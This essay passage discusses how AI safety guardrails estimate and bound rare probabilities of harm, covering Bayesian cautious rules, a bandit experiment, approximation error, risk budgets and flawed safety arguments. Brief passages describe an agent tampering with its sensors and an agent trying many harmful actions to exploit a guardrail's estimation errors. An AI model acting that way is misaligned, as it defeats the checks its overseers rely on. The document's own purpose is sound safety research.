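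In the opening case, the products are $10^{-8}$ for the benign theory and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the dangerous one. The bound is therefore 0.5, and the guardrail blocks the action.

The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the theories are distinct and form a countable list, and that the true theory has a positive prior probability. If the true theory isn't on the list, the posterior may never converge. For example, if a coin is fair but the only theories are a 60% and a 40% chance of heads, the posterior probability of each theory swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever.

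The theorem also doesn't give the amount of data needed. Its proof applies only once the true theory is the most probable one, and after that the most probable theory would give the right answer without extra caution. The cautious rule is more useful before that point. It underestimates the harm only if some less harmful theory has a large enough lead in posterior probability to outweigh the difference in harm. If the dangerous theory in the opening case is true, the bound holds until that theory's posterior probability falls below about $2 \times 10^{-8}$.

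Data about rare harm distinguish between theories slowly. With each observation, the log posterior odds in favour of the true theory grow on average by the KL divergence between the theories. Suppose two theories differ only in the probability of harm per observation, which is $10^{-8}$ under one and $10^{-5}$ under the other. If the lower figure is right, it takes about 1.2 million observations to raise the odds in its favour by a factor of 100,000.

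### Keeping a set of plausible theories

An AI system's observations are usually not independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees later. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give a second bound for this case, which takes the highest probability of harm over a set of plausible theories.

1. As data arrive, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability does not increase on average.
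2. A result called Ville's inequality then implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below $\delta$ times its prior probability.
3. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times that prior probability, a set that keeps every theory with a posterior probability of at least $\alpha$ will contain the truth at all times, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

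The paper uses a slightly larger set, which contains every theory whose posterior probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior probability of that theory and all more probable ones.

This bound still requires the true theory to be on the list, and choosing $\alpha$ requires a lower limit on that theory's prior probability. The choice of $\delta$ also affects which actions the guardrail approves. Suppose that both theories in the opening case started with a prior probability of at least 0.1, and the analyst wants a 95% guarantee. An $\alpha$ of 0.004 is then small enough, but the resulting set excludes the dangerous theory. The bound is therefore $10^{-8}$, so the guardrail approves an action whose predictive probability of harm is five times the limit.

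The guarantee is valid, but it allows a 5% chance that the bound is wrong, which is far larger than the probability of harm it is meant to rule out. To keep the total probability of harm below one in a million, $\delta$ must be below one in a million, so $\alpha$ must be below $10^{-7}$.

A small $\alpha$ also helps with theories that the data can't distinguish. For example, one theory might concern whether harm occurs and another whether the system's sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well. A small enough $\alpha$ will very probably keep both. The guardrail can then block a first attempt to tamper with the sensors if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

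Neither theorem covers a continuous parameter, such as the rate in the running example. If we use the posterior density instead of the posterior probability, the cautious rate for a load above 100 is $9/110$, which gives a probability of $2.8 \times 10^{-4}$. Using the density of the log rate gives a cautious rate of $10/110$ and a probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$. The answer therefore depends on the scale, and both probabilities are millions of times higher than the predictive probability of $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$.

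### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit game with ten actions, called arms. Each arm has ten features that are either 0 or 1, and a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the average reward. The agent knows the features and initially assigns equal probability to all 1,024 possible vectors. Each reward includes random noise with a variance of 1. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, which the experimenters count as a death. The arms with the highest average reward are therefore also the most likely to cause an explosion. An episode lasts at most 25 actions.

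They ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several limits on the probability of harm:

- A guardrail that knew the true vector had almost no deaths at low limits, but many at a limit of 0.1.
- The posterior predictive guardrail had no deaths at low limits. At higher limits it had frequent deaths and generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the truth.
- The guardrail based on a set of theories depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 0 it rejected almost every action, so both deaths and rewards were low. With $\alpha$ near 1 it rejected few actions and deaths were frequent.
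- The guardrail for independent data was about as conservative as the set with a low $\alpha$, even though the data here were not independent.

They also checked how often the set's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. Overall, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the high rate came from less dangerous actions, where an overestimate matters least. For actions with a true probability of harm of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. A guardrail should therefore be scored separately on the most dangerous actions.

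The theorem offers little protection at those settings. Each vector has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005, and there is no guarantee when $\alpha$ is above about 0.001.

The experiment doesn't test small probabilities or approximate posteriors. With only 1,024 vectors, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. By the rule of three, observing no deaths in 10,000 episodes only shows, with about 95% confidence, that the chance of a death is below $3 \times 10^{-4}$ per episode.

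### How errors in the posterior affect each rule

The next table shows the value each rule would give in the opening case if the approximation assigned too little probability to the dangerous theory. The guardrail blocks the action when the entry is above the limit of $10^{-6}$.

| Rule | Exact posterior | 100 times too low | 1,000 times too low | Theory dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | $5.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
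| Largest posterior times harm | 0.5 | 0.5 | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| Set with $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ | 0.5 | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| Set with $\alpha = 10^{-9}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $10^{-8}$ |

The cautious rules still work when the approximation error is small, but they fail abruptly once it grows too large. If the approximation provably never understates a theory's probability by more than a factor of $c$, dividing $\alpha$ by $c$ restores the guarantee for the set. Multiplying the estimated predictive probability by $c$ gives an upper bound on the exact value. Both corrections require a bound on the ratio of the exact posterior density to the approximate one, which is often unavailable for variational fits.

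No value of $\alpha$ helps if the approximation drops the theory. However, a cautious rule only requires finding the dangerous theory once. The ratio of its prior times likelihood to that of the benign theory then gives the posterior odds without the normalising constant. About 300,000 draws would include the dangerous theory at least once with 95% probability, and a search that favours harmful theories might find it much sooner. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list an efficient search of this kind as an open problem, along with approximation error. They suggest training a neural network to propose theories, but the search would still miss any dangerous theory that the network never proposed.

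An agent might also learn to exploit mistakes in the risk estimate. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. An error rate measured on ordinary actions can therefore greatly understate the error rate on actions an agent has selected.

### How large a margin to leave for estimation error

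Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a guardrail that uses an approximate posterior directly. They would train a predictor to estimate posterior probabilities for statements in natural language, without rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than not answering, would raise the log odds of harm by at least a threshold. They say the threshold should be conservative enough to allow for estimation error, but they don't say how conservative.

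A guardrail can use a bound on the predictor's error to decide whether a posterior probability lies below a limit $h$. If the error is at most $d$ with high probability, the guardrail can require an estimate below $h - d$. Because $d$ bounds the absolute error, a limit of one in a million requires $d$ to be below one in a million, or the guardrail can never approve anything. The paper proposing this rule leaves the size of the error to future work and suggests that a separate estimate of it could eventually adjust the threshold.

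An absolute margin also doesn't translate into a useful margin on the log-odds scale. When two probabilities are small, the difference in their log odds is nearly the logarithm of their ratio. Dropping the dangerous theory in the opening case changes the probability by only 0.000005 but the log odds by 6.2, a factor of 500.

The log-odds rule limits the relative increase in the probability of harm, so it can't replace a limit on the probability itself. If the probability of harm is already 0.001, an answer that adds $5 \times 10^{-6}$ raises the log odds by only 0.005 and would be allowed under most thresholds. The paper's rule also replaces probabilities below some small constant with that constant to avoid infinite log odds. The constant has to be well below the limit on the probability of harm, because the guardrail can't distinguish between probabilities smaller than the constant.

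The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger. It bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to allow serious harm, by multiplying two quantities:

- the largest share of such predictors, before training, among those with similar training loss
- the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that the product of the two quantities should be small, but acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. Their theorem does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by limited data or computation, such as when a variational fit drops one improbable theory.

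### Dividing a limit over repeated decisions

Limiting the probability of harm for each action can still allow a high probability of harm over a whole episode. In the bandit experiment, 25 actions that each have a 0.1 probability of harm would end in an explosion 93% of the time. To keep the probability for the whole episode below 0.1, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.004.

The simplest method is to divide the total limit by the number of actions. If the individual probabilities are right, this keeps the total probability of harm within the limit, because the probability of at least one harmful event is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, even when the events are dependent. A system that takes a million actions under a total limit of 0.001 would need a limit of $10^{-9}$ for each action.

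Dividing the total limit among actions can be far too strict when the actions share the same uncertainty, as when repeated loads share an unknown rate. Suppose the system in the opening case repeats its action 1,000 times. Adding the predictive probabilities gives 0.005. But if the dangerous theory is true, harm is almost certain within the first few attempts, so later attempts add almost nothing to the probability of any harm. That probability, which is the one to compare with the total limit, is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 250 times lower than the sum.

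Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also mention a running budget, in which the system subtracts each action's estimated risk from the total. This lets the system use more of the budget on a few valuable actions. But this method relies on every estimate, and an action whose risk is badly underestimated uses almost none of the budget.

Their log-odds thresholds need the same care. If 1,000 answers each raise the log odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add up, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000. They therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment and state that meeting the limit for each answer doesn't guarantee meeting the deployment limit.

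### What to report

Judging whether an action meets a limit requires more than a single number. The table below shows an example report for a structure that must carry 1,000 loads like those in the running example, with a total failure probability below one in a million.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The next load exceeds 100, given ten past loads that sum to 10 |
| Estimate | $10^{-10.4}$, from a ratio of two Laplace approximations |
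| Error bound | Proven upper bound of $10^{-8.6}$, from the density ratio of a logistic fit, if loads are exponential |
| Independent check | $10^{-10.4}$, from the saddlepoint formula for the log load |
| Limit for each load | $10^{-9}$, which is $10^{-6}$ divided by 1,000 |

Writing the estimate as a power of ten makes a relative error easy to see. Zero cannot be written this way, so an analyst who saw no occurrences has to report an upper limit instead.

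The entry for the error bound should make clear whether the bound is proven or estimated, and absolute or relative. A standard error from repeated runs measures only sampling noise, which was a small part of the error when researchers used splitting on language models.

Agreement between methods is good evidence only if the methods would fail for different reasons. The variational fit, a first-order reliability calculation based on it, and a perfect splitting run from it all put the probability of a load above 100 at about $10^{-14}$. All three results are thousands of times too low because they use the same fitted tail. A calculation that uses the prior and likelihood directly would reveal the error.

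### Safety factors, proven bounds and overcaution

Using a safety factor means multiplying the estimate by a constant before comparing it with the limit. With a factor of 10, the estimate in the report becomes $3.9 \times 10^{-10}$ and the structure passes. An engineer who insists on proof would reject the same structure because the proven bound, $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$, is above the limit, even though the true failure probability per load is 26 times below it.

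The factor is hard to choose. The opening case needs a factor of about 500, and the variational fit for a load above 100 needs 4,200. No factor can correct an estimate of zero. Tests on problems with known answers can suggest a reasonable value, but only if the new problem has similar tails. A proven bound doesn't require this similarity, though it still depends on the model.

An analyst can use a proven upper bound on the probability of harm alongside an estimate of it. If the bound is below the threshold, the analyst can approve the action without a safety factor. If the bound is above the threshold but the estimate is far below it, a tighter bound or an independent method is worth the extra computation. If neither is available, a safety factor is a judgement about how wrong the estimation method might be, and the report should present it as one.

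Rejecting safe actions also means losing their benefits. If the harm would be a million times as large as the action's benefit, the expected loss equals the benefit when the probability of harm is one in a million. A limit of one in a million therefore already accounts for how much worse harm is than a missed opportunity, and applying that limit to the most cautious theory's estimate counts the same concern twice.

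Suppose the dangerous theory's posterior probability were $10^{-7}$ instead of $10^{-5}$. The predictive probability of harm would be $6 \times 10^{-8}$, about 17 times below the limit, but the cautious theory would still give 0.5 and block the action. The best argument for blocking it is that the posterior probability depends on a prior that might be wrong. The action becomes unacceptable if the dangerous theory is about 20 times more probable than calculated, so the analyst can ask whether the prior could be off by that much. This is a better question than whether any plausible theory predicts harm.

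Bengio, Cohen and colleagues recognise that, however much data is collected, some theories consistent with it might treat harmless actions as harmful. They suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues note that their guardrail assumes that withholding an answer is safe. This may be false in an emergency, when the probability of harm from doing nothing should also be considered.

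*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that taking tiny probabilities seriously would prohibit almost anything if the claimed disaster is big enough. It replies that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works for AI risk as a whole, but not for a guardrail that compares each action's probability of harm with a very small threshold.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

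A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two possibilities. If $X$ is the harm and $A$ means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose a report gives the probability of a disaster as one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a flaw.

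Several error rates have been cited to support the one-in-a-thousand figure. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. These rates are only rough guides, since a safety calculation may be checked more carefully than an ordinary paper, and many of the errors would not change a conclusion.

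Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In a Bayesian estimate, using the wrong family of distributions for the loads is a model error, and a variational fit with the wrong tail is a calculation error.

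Their example of a safety argument with many steps comes from particle physics. One analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven would create a dangerous form of matter below $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw after the collider had run for five years. The argument used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still very low, below $10^{-12}$ per year.

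Beyond a certain point, a smaller calculated probability barely changes the total probability of harm, because the calculation itself may be flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. If the chance of a flaw in the calculation is one in 10,000 and the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in 1,000, the total chance of disaster is about $10^{-7}$ whether the calculation gives $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-40}$.

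One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true probability is lower. Ord and colleagues answer that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. A second objection is that their argument would prohibit everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil causes a disaster. They reply that with no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if the one-in-a-billion figure had a 90% chance of standing, the remaining 10% would raise the overall estimate to about $10^{-7}$.

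The hardest quantity to estimate is the probability of harm when the calculation is flawed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the loads in the report on the structure are not exponential, and that under a more realistic model the probability of a load above 100 is $10^{-4}$. The overall probability is then about $10^{-6}$, a thousand times the limit for each load, and a better approximation to the posterior would not change it.

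A second, independent argument reduces the chance that a conclusion depends on a flaw. If two calculations each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Two programs that share a model, a data set or a fitted posterior do not have independent errors. Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication and having a second team try to show that the risk is real.

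A record of similar actions can help limit the other factor, the probability of harm if the calculation is flawed. Three million comparable actions without harm would put the probability of harm below one in a million with 95% confidence. If people chose those actions without relying on the calculation, this limit applies even when the calculation is wrong. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the limit would reduce the contribution from flaws to about $10^{-9}$, but only for actions that resemble the earlier ones.
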